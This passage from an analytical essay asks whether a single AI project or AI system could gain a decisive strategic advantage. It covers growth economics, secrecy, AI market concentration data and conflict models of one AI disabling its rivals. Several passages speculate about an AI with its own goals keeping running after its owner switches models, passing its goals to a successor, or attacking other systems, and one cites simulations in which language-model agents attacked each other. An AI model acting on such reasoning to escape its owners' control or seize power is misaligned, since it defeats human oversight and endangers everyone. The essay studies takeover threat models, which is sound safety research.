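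One reason even that economy might grow more slowly is that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back everything else. Binder replies that workers who lost their old jobs could move to the remaining tasks. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. But this works only if people can learn the remaining tasks. Unemployed drivers won't relieve a shortage of engineers if they can't learn to fix a chip factory's machines.

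Another reason is that as manufactured goods became cheap, people would spend a growing share of their money on services they want from other people, such as babysitting. This could keep measured economic growth low while factories multiplied. Binder therefore measures physical output, which is also more relevant to dominance, since an army's strength depends on how many drones it has, not on what they cost. New ideas may also become harder to find, but this doesn't affect Binder's basic calculation, which assumes no new technology. It is a bigger problem for Davidson's argument, because the larger economy outgrows its rivals only if its technology keeps improving.

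Slow adoption and regulation could delay this growth. Binder thinks that a few years' delay would make little difference in the end, and that regulation would drive construction to more permissive places. But a few years could matter a great deal in a rivalry between AI systems. If regulators kept the leader from growing for two years while a competitor elsewhere doubled its output every year, the competitor's output would quadruple relative to the leader's.

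A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy this output, since factories today ultimately make things people want. Demand could limit growth as long as people remained in control and used the economy mainly for their own consumption. But that limit might not apply to governments building weapons or an AI system building more factories.

Past accelerations in economic growth also give some reason to think that another large one is possible. According to Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. But three eras are very few to extrapolate from, and these figures are for humanity as a whole, so they aren't evidence about whether one part would outgrow the rest.

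### Keeping inventions secret

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth, A, publishes nothing. After five years, A can use all 500 discoveries, though it made only a tenth of them, and each of the others can use only 450.

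Kokotajlo thought that in the industrial era a 30-year lead in technology might have been enough to conquer the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Companies sometimes have leads this long already, and he thought a company could guard its secrets for a few years more easily than a country could for decades.

Kokotajlo later withdrew an important part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The nine other projects together publish 90 discoveries a year, so they would need nearly seven months to match A's 50 secrets. If everyone worked ten times as fast, they would need only about 20 days, and A would have to hold 500 secrets to keep a lead of nearly seven months.

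A's lead in time would stay the same if all its progress came from its own discoveries and its rivals followed the same path later, as in Davidson's equation. The lead shrinks when most of what A uses is public. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, though he offers no calculation for the figure. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo replied that it might. His correction therefore weakens the argument but doesn't settle it.

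Paul Christiano had objected to the original argument that a company that sells its inventions can spend the revenue on more research and computing power, so one that keeps them to itself should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies had funded unprofitable AI research for years. But if the economy doubled every year, a project living off a fixed fund would have an eighth of its original relative wealth after three years. A project can avoid part of this problem by selling its AI's services without revealing how the AI works, though rivals could still study its answers.

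### Six months ahead

In a discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and the study of foreign products happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere might still take months to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they could make it. Spies would also have less to steal if AI systems did the sensitive work and few people knew the secrets.

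Davidson replied that the followers would use AI too. Copying a working product should be easier than inventing it, so he saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without comparable AI, while Davidson had been imagining followers that had built or bought it. Davidson accepted that, in a very fast intelligence explosion, AI that was six months behind could be too weak to help followers copy the leader's products in time.

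But he expected software progress to level off eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if building up factories still took many years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two processes to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the useful machinery by then. How much a six-month head start is worth depends on how fast the factories multiply. For two economies that are otherwise equal:

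| Time for output to double | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share of their total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 54% |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 59% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

Binder and others estimate yearly doubling with current technology. At that rate, a six-month lead gives a modest advantage. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if robots become much better soon after the intelligence explosion. He gave a probability between 5 and 50 per cent that superintelligent systems could get from a data centre to tiny self-copying machines in less than three months.

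They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-place developer. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson answered that much of the necessary knowledge is on isolated computers or in people's heads, and that rebuilding ASML's factories would take many months. He worried more that the leader might go beyond growth by sabotaging other AI projects, and stay the only one with superintelligent AI for years.

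### One company against the world

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which might give it almost all of the world's mental labour. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another developer caught up.

He estimates this capital at $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its machines every month to reach $512 trillion in nine months. If they doubled every year instead, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then, and would need between eight and nine years in total to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in that time.

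Davidson first based his estimate on what robots could do immediately after AI matches people, but later decided it was better to use what they could do at the end of the software intelligence explosion. This makes fast doublings more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed. The government would see the company's industrial and military potential growing, and would have to not step in. However, a single company could refuse harmful sales more easily than a country full of competing firms.

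An AI system acting on its own goals would be under the same time pressure, and would also have to keep control of machines that the company legally owned.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that output might increase a billionfold if machines could collect the rest and there were enough raw materials. Whoever controlled most of this energy would dominate economically.

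A country with 60 per cent of world output might capture only 60 per cent of the new resources, leaving its share unchanged, especially if others saw the danger and expanded too. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might get much more than a proportional share, but is not certain. A head start would help most if early machines multiplied quickly and latecomers could not seize the resources those machines had claimed.

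Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a leader has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others can catch up by copying its technology. But if the leader has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, copying its technology will not give the others more sunlight or metal. They would have to negotiate or fight for a larger share.

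Even a leader with an enormous economy might not be able to control a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, he noted, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked the problem. A leader with vastly better technology might eventually find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation, but a rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act before it lost its deterrent.

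## Is AI development now concentrating on one leader?

A company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it first had the best AI to itself. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether any single project could get that far ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". An AI would improve its own program, become better at improving it, and within weeks or hours be far more intelligent than anything else. He called this jump "FOOM", and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared his predictions with Robin Hanson's. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as many people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention helping others to make the next, the way gears led to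 the steam engine and then to railways.

They disagree largely about how much of a project's progress comes from work that nobody else can use. Suppose every project improves by 3 per cent a week through shared innovations, and one project gains another 1 per cent a week from work it keeps to itself. After ten weeks it is about 10 per cent ahead. If its private gain were 20 per cent a week, it would be about six times as capable as the others by then. Yudkowsky later wrote a report on the economics of intelligence explosions, in which he called the whole subject an open problem and devoted a section to whether such explosions would be local or distributed.

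Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a third possibility, comprehensive AI services, in which developers build AI systems to do particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. AI research also consists of tasks, so these services could speed up the development of new services without any single agent improving itself. If Drexler is right, anyone who built a self-improving agent would release it into a world that already had superhuman services, and people could use some of them to check it.

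One company could own all the AI services. Drexler points out that pooling experience speeds up learning and spreads its cost, as with self-driving vehicles. A company with a million cars on the road can learn from all of them, which gives it an advantage over a company with a thousand. A market for AI services could therefore still become concentrated.

### Why one firm might serve the whole market

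In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) studied the market for foundation models, which are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one is expensive, but answering each extra request is cheap. A single model can also correct prose, plan holidays, find errors in code and give health advice, so its owner can spread the cost of training over many industries. The published version (2025) warns of potential natural monopolies.

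A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a competitive model, and customers want ten units of AI service. If one firm serves them all, its training cost is $1 billion per unit. If two firms serve five units each, each has to train its own model, so the training cost is $2 billion per unit. If running the model adds $0.5 billion per unit, the single firm could charge $2 billion per unit and make a profit, while each of the two firms would lose money at that price.

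This advantage shrinks as the market grows. If customers wanted 100 units, the single firm would spend $0.6 billion per unit and the two firms would spend $0.7 billion. But training costs have been growing too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on computing power for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, training such a model would cost $10 billion by about 2027. The small teams that Wu imagined building many independent AI systems in secret could not afford that.

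A larger market does not necessarily make room for more developers, because developers also choose how much to spend. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year and each developer must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. Leaving aside running costs, there is room for six developers. If the market doubles, there could be room for twelve, but if each developer also doubles its training budget to win customers from the others, there is still room for only six. A developer cannot recover its training costs if its model fails, which gives newcomers a reason to stay away. Such rivalry can keep the number of developers small, but it does not reduce it to one.

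Fierce competition may also come before concentration, so low prices are poor evidence that the market will stay competitive. In November 2024, users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the higher-ranked one only about 55 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. If firms with nearly identical products keep undercutting each other, none earns back its training costs, and some eventually have to leave the market or sell.

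Data and staff may reinforce a lead. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes the markets for the data a model learns from, the data it needs to do a particular job, and the predictions it makes. A firm could have an advantage in one market but not the others. Large technology companies hold much of the private data that people generate online. Newcomers may find it harder to collect the rest, since Korinek and Vipra report that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Developers can make up for a shortage by using AI to generate training data, but this takes more computing power, which favours whoever has the most. Researchers also prefer to work where they can use the most chips.

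The investment research firm Morningstar thinks some of these advantages have begun to appear. *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which using a product improves it, which attracts more use. Morningstar also expects leading developers to get discounts on computing power and to benefit from what they learned in earlier training runs. It does not consider these advantages fully formed, and it expects several companies to have them, so they would protect the leaders from newcomers but not from each other.

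### What keeps rivals close

Companies that fall behind have a reason to give their technology away. Korinek and Vipra describe how Meta, which was late to develop language models, released its Llama models for anyone to download. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not hurt its main business, and they attracted users who might not have paid for a second-rate product. Other companies can also build on an open model instead of paying to train their own from scratch. In the natural-monopoly example, this would spare them much of the $10 billion cost that gives the single firm its advantage.

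Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, a method known as distillation. Morningstar attributes the strong performance of Chinese open models partly to large-scale distillation of American ones. Distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking, because the imitator needs a stronger model to learn from. A leader that stopped selling access to its best model would make distillation much harder.

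Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which by late 2026 expected to earn more than OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model was among the top three in a popular ranking. But staff can also move to the largest companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups.

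Investors and suppliers often back several developers. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, Inflection and the French developer Mistral. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Anthropic although it develops competing models. An investor who does not know which developer will win can reduce the risk by backing several, and a chipmaker with five large customers is in a stronger position than one with only one. But in October 2024 OpenAI asked new investors not to fund its rivals.

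### Who has led since 2023

The market has so far developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large technical lead. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4. Yudkowsky could still be right, because he predicted a jump at some point in AI's development, not that every early lead would grow. GPT-4 could also do much less AI research than today's models.

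The research organisation Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the top model had changed 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and together the two models kept the company first for more than six months. In the year from June 2025, Epoch's scores appear to put OpenAI first for all but about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Counting changes in the top model therefore makes OpenAI's lead look much less secure than it was.

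OpenAI's lead was often tiny, however. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.6 respectively, a difference of about a week at the recent rate of progress. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and it sometimes revises old scores. In June ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had gone one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but in the data Epoch published in July, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead.

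These were each developer's best scores in the July data, which covers models released up to mid-June 2026. The last column converts the difference into months at 15 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Approximate distance from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
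| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 months |

The margins of error are wide. Google's range, from 152.5 to 163.0, includes both leaders' scores. Still, the table suggests that two companies are close together in the lead, with a larger group several months behind. xAI's position suggests that a newcomer with enough money can reach the leading group quickly but may struggle to stay there.

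The order may have changed since. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 large models between 7 October and 18 November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and four models in Google's Gemini 4 series. That brought their total for the year to 44.

### How far behind the followers are

Open models are a good test of how quickly technology spreads, because anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average had been three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

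The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch counts an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is better by more than the statistical uncertainty. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points, which is also about six months of progress at 15 points a year.

The true lag may be longer still. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their public scores. Companies also keep some of their best models from the public, so public rankings can't measure how much they or their partners can do with those models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software by itself, and its partners were using the model before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*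 (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch infers that AI was finding flaws on a large scale.

Because progress is faster now, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A six-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 4 points at the old rate and means about 7.5 points at the new one. A point on the index is not a fixed amount of power, so nobody can say how much more the leader could do to its rivals with the extra 3.5 points.

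Chinese developers have also stayed close behind American ones. According to Epoch AI, every model that led the index from 2023 until its analysis came from the United States. Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. This is what one would expect if followers copied well but leaders kept making new advances. This pattern also makes it less important to a government which company leads, since the followers most likely to catch up with OpenAI have been other American companies.

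### Revenue and market share

The company with the most customers can lose its position quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products had 39 per cent of the market for generative AI, and Microsoft products based on its models had another 30 per cent. Google had 7 per cent. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. But Anthropic's bankers expected its revenue in 2026 to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expected its own to be $35 billion.

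Some of the difference is due to accounting. When a customer buys AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud company's share. But even if Anthropic made all its sales this way and cloud companies kept a fifth, Anthropic's revenue would still be about $42 billion under OpenAI's method, so accounting probably doesn't explain the change in ranking.

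Anthropic gained mainly because businesses started to spend heavily on AI that writes software, and its product Claude Code did well in that market. OpenAI's lead in chatbots gave it little protection when the most profitable use of AI changed. The same could happen to Anthropic. Mint reports that a few very large customers account for an unusually high share of business spending on AI agents, and that many heavy users have begun switching to cheaper models. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic.

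In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) argues that Anthropic's stock-market listing left two main contenders and that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". In a down round, a company has to sell shares at a lower valuation than before, which can make investors and staff doubt its prospects. But investors had recently valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion, not far below the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was reportedly seeking, so OpenAI can probably afford to compete for some time. Even if Pejic is right, the field would still have two contenders rather than a single leader.

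Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, thinks the structure of the AI market is not settled. He describes four possible futures, which depend on whether AI remains expensive to develop and whether customers come to see different models as interchangeable. If development becomes cheap and models are interchangeable, many companies sell them. If development is cheap but models differ, companies specialise. If development is expensive but models are interchangeable, a few huge firms sell them. The market is most concentrated if models remain different and each generation needs more money, computing power and private data than the last. Even then, Gahntz expects large technology companies to control the market, not a single company.

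### Chips and computing power

The supply of chips is much more concentrated than the development of AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data centre graphics processors. Several other companies had near-monopolies in their own parts of the supply chain, including ASML in manufacturing equipment and TSMC in chip production.

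The 98 per cent figure covers only one type of chip. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google had nearly 100 outside customers for its own chips, called TPUs, by November. Microsoft was running some of its own AI on its Maia 200 chip by October, and plans to use the Maia family on a much larger scale from 2027. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give it control of a platform where developers share models. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers are therefore moving into one another's businesses.

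A chip supplier that sells to everyone helps keep several developers in the race. But if chips were scarce, the supplier could decide the race by selling most of them to one developer, even one without a better model. Korinek and Vipra mention that the US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about how Nvidia allocates its chips.

Google's resources were not enough to give it the best released AI model in the June data, where it was about 6 points behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has its own chips, a cloud business and large amounts of private data, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to base its future AI models on Google's. Google may have had stronger unreleased models, and it may yet use its resources to catch up, but so far companies with fewer resources of their own have been able to compete by renting chips.

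### A company's lead and an AI system's lead

Even if one company won most of the market, its AI system would not control a similar share of the world's computing power. For example, Anthropic sells Claude partly through cloud companies, so some copies run on machines that other companies own and can switch off.

Frequent new releases also make it harder for one AI system to dominate. If training gives each OpenAI model different goals from the last, then several different AI systems led during the company's long periods at the top, most of them for only a few weeks each. To dominate, a model with its own goals would have to use its lead within those weeks, pass its goals on to its successor, or keep running after its owner had moved the customers and chips to the next model.

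## Could a stronger AI system defeat its rivals before they can defend themselves?

An AI system that led for only a few weeks could hardly outgrow its rivals, but it might try to disable them while it was still ahead. No AI system is known to have permanently disabled another, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of conflict.

### The advantage of a larger force

Economists describe how resources affect a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side spends into its chance of winning. A common version is:

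p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

A and B are the resources that two AI systems put into the conflict, and p is the probability that the system that puts in A wins. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is.

| A's advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

The parameter m measures how much a resource advantage improves a system's odds of winning a fight. If m = 1, a system with ten times its rival's resources still loses about one fight in eleven. If it had to win ten such fights to become dominant, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of winning them all. If m = 3, the chance would be 99 per cent. Nobody has measured m for conflicts between AI systems, so a resource advantage alone is weak evidence of who would win.

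In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

If k is 0.01, a system with 200 units has a 73 per cent chance against one with 100. If both grow tenfold, to 2,000 and 1,000, the chance rises above 99.99 per cent. The first formula gives the same odds in both cases. If the second formula is closer to the truth, growth across all the systems could make a leader much more dangerous even if its relative lead stayed the same.

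### When rivalry collapses into dominance

In the 1990s the economist Jack Hirshleifer used the first formula to study when rivals can coexist without a government above them. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much of the total each side controls.

Suppose A and B always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and each round of fighting determines how resources are divided for the next. The ratio of A's resources to B's is then raised to the power m each round, where m measures how decisive fighting is. With m = 0.5, a fourfold advantage shrinks to twofold, then to about 1.4 times, and eventually disappears. With m = 2, an advantage of only 10 per cent grows to 21 per cent, then 46 per cent, and after six rounds A has more than 400 times as much as B. Hirshleifer concluded that rivalry can last only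 if m is below 1. Each side also needs enough income to survive, since a rival that runs out of resources leaves the contest even if fighting is not very decisive.

He also found that the weaker side often has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, which he called the paradox of power. Suppose A has 200 units and B has 100. Whatever they don't spend on fighting produces income, and they divide their combined income in proportion to what each spent on fighting (m = 1). An extra unit spent on fighting reduces combined income by one unit whichever side spends it, and its effect on the division depends only on how much each side is already spending. Both sides therefore spend the same amount, 75 units, which is three quarters of B's resources but only three eighths of A's. A produces 125 units with what remains and B produces 25, and each receives half of the total.

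This equality breaks down once A has more than three times B's resources, because B can no longer match A's spending on fighting. But even at ten to one, B can get a surprisingly large share. If A has 1,000 units and B has 100, B puts everything into fighting, and A does best by spending about 232, which gives it about 70 per cent of the income. With m = 3, A gets about 91 per cent.

The two results differ mainly because the rivals are fighting over different things. When they fight over income, A prefers to keep most of its resources productive, and B survives. When they fight over the resources themselves, the winner of one round is stronger in the next. A conflict between AI systems over customers might resemble the first case, and one over data centres might resemble the second. A system that cared more about removing B than about its own output would also put far more of its resources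 into fighting than the paradox of power suggests.

### One rival at a time

A leader that faces several rivals does better if it can fight them separately. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better for the case in which every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the opposing force. If the units are equally effective, the difference between the squares of the two forces stays constant throughout the battle, so the winner's survivors are:

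√(larger force² − smaller force²)

A force of 1,000 that meets a force of 500 therefore wins with about 866 units left. After beating a second force of 500, it has about 707 left, and after beating a third, it has 500. But if the three smaller forces fight together, their 1,500 units defeat the 1,000 with about 1,118 left.

Under this square law, doubling the number of units is worth as much as making each unit four times as effective. An AI system with many ordinary robots could therefore defeat one with fewer but much better robots. If units fight only one-to-one, each side loses the same number of units, so a force of 1,000 would have none left after fighting two forces of 500.

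Lanchester's law fits robots and drones better than software. A copy of an AI system that fails to break into a rival's computers can try again, unless the failure reveals where it runs. A system also gets the full advantage of its numbers only if all of its copies work together.

Simulations provide some evidence that a stronger AI system could not count on fighting its rivals one at a time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on games in which language models could choose to attack one another. In the basic version, 52 games between two agents ended in war, and both agents attacked at the same time in 27 of them. With more than two agents, 65 games ended in war, and more than one agent attacked in 51 of them. These attackers were not necessarily allies, and some may have been attacking each other. When the agents knew that a game would last exactly ten periods, it always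 ended in war.

### Attack, defence and lag

A contest function compares two sides at a single moment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think timing is especially important in contests between AI systems, because the first system may be able to act before the second is ready. Their lag-attack-defence model has four time variables.

- Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it is pursuing its own goals freely and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
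- Attack time is how long the system then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence.
- Lag is how long after the first system the second one begins its takeoff.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready, and fails against one that does. The first system can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second has its defence ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Since takeoff time is the same for both, it cancels out, and one system wins if:

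attack time < defence time + lag

Because the defender starts later, it has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack.

Suppose that an attack takes 60 days on average, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 30, with standard deviations of 20, 10 and 15 days. If the three times are independent and normally distributed, defence time plus lag is on average 10 days shorter than attack time. The standard deviation of this difference is √(20² + 10² + 15²), or about 27 days, so the leader attacks before its rivals can defend themselves in about 36 per cent of cases. The table changes the averages one at a time to show how much each matters, and its last two rows halve the standard deviations along with the averages.

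| Change to the example | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Lag of 10 days | 13% |
| Lag of 60 days | 77% |
| Defence takes 10 days | 23% |
| Attack and defence twice as fast, same lag | 70% |
| Attack, defence and lag all half as long | 36% |

If AI makes attack and defence twice as fast, the leader's chance doubles if followers take just as long to reach the same level, but stays the same if they also arrive twice as soon. The dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo about whether AI would speed up copying as much as invention therefore matters here too. The gap between the leading developers' best models has recently ranged from about a week to ten months, which is wide enough to allow almost any answer.

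Someone who cannot put numbers on the three times can still rank them from longest to shortest, in one of six possible orders. The leader certainly wins in the four orders where attack time is not the longest. In the other two, the leader wins if defence time and lag together are longer than attack time. A person who considered all six orders equally likely should therefore give a single winner at least a two-thirds chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider someone who is confident that the lag will last months while attack and defence take days. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

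The speed of takeoff has no effect in this simple model, which seems to contradict Bostrom. He imagined a project with a six-month lead that takes nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its follower reaches the crossover, and he thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement arises because the model assumes that a finished defence always works, however much more capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of success depended on how capable each side was, as in a contest function. This is a large concession, since a defence that a system could build in 20 days might well not stop a far more capable attacker.

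### Whether the leader would attack

A system that could win might still decide that an attack was not worth the risk. In the next version of the model, the leader attacks only if its expected result is better than leaving the rival alone:

p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of not attacking

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, living alongside its rival at 20, and a failed attack at 0. It needs at least a 20 per cent chance of success to attack, so the 36 per cent in the example is enough. If the rival would retaliate after a failed attack, lowering the value of failure to −100, the leader needs a 60 per cent chance and holds back. It also holds back if trade raises the value of living alongside the rival to 50 and failure is worth 0. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

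Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to value winning far above the alternatives, because a surviving rival may interfere with its plans or even overtake it and attack first. They expect the defender to prepare a defence in nearly all cases, since it would lose everything if it were disabled. They therefore predict that the leader will attack and the defender will resist unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This prediction depends on the leader's goals. A system that would gain little from controlling everything, or that needed its rival's products, would have much less reason to attack.

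They think the outcome changes little if each system can choose whether to attack or defend. A follower's attack succeeds only if lag plus attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, which happens in about one case in 200 with the figures above. The leader might also strike while the follower is still preparing, so the follower will normally defend. They expect the leader to attack, because they consider a failed attack roughly as good for it as a successful defence, since both leave two hostile systems in place. This comparison seems too generous to the attacker, because a leader that spent its time on an attack has no defence ready if the rival survives and strikes back.

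Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less attractive. If a system thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, its chance of a successful attack drops from 36 to 18 per cent. It also has more reason to fear an attack, so a defence becomes more valuable. Political scientists, by contrast, often argue that better information about each other's strength helps rivals avoid war, but they assume the rivals can use that information to reach an agreement, which the model does not include.

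Having more rivals similarly lowers the leader's chance of being the only survivor, because it has to reach every rival before that rival's defence is ready. Suppose there are three rivals, each with the defence time and lag from the example, and the leader can attack all three at once without slowing down. It beats all of them in about 15 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for one rival. If it has to divide its computing power between the three attacks, each will take longer and its chance of beating all three will be lower still. The rivals don't have to cooperate to gain this advantage, though each must finish its own defence.

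Commenters on the draft thought that a more realistic model would favour the leader, which could use its extra information and resources in many ways besides a single attack or defence. For example, it might lengthen the lag by slowing its rivals' progress long before it tried to disable them. The objection is fair, but the rivals would also have more options, including asking people for help.

The paper still seems to be a draft. The Center for AI Safety's page *Simon Goldstein* lists it without a journal, although it names one for another paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The model's predictions have therefore had less scrutiny than readers might assume from its equations.

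### Agreement instead of war

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there is normally some way of dividing the disputed resources that each side would prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning them in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, A would gain 50 from a war and B would gain 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, would therefore leave both better off than war would.

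In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational rivals might fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. If A and B each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war. Their demands add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI strength may be especially easy to misjudge. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities, and that one side could enter a conflict without knowing that the other had already compromised its computers.

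Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. If A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year, B has to expect that A will demand more then, whatever A promises today, so B might prefer to fight now. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that both problems would affect AI systems and that the second would be severe. Anything the follower gave up would strengthen the leader, which could still attack afterwards.

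However, AI systems might be better than people at making binding promises. One commenter suggested that they might make agreements they could not break. They would then act like a single agent pursuing a mixture of their goals, weighted by how strong each system had been. This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no system had beaten the rest. Nobody has shown that AI systems can bind themselves like this, and the agreement would have to hold even if an owner retrained one of them.

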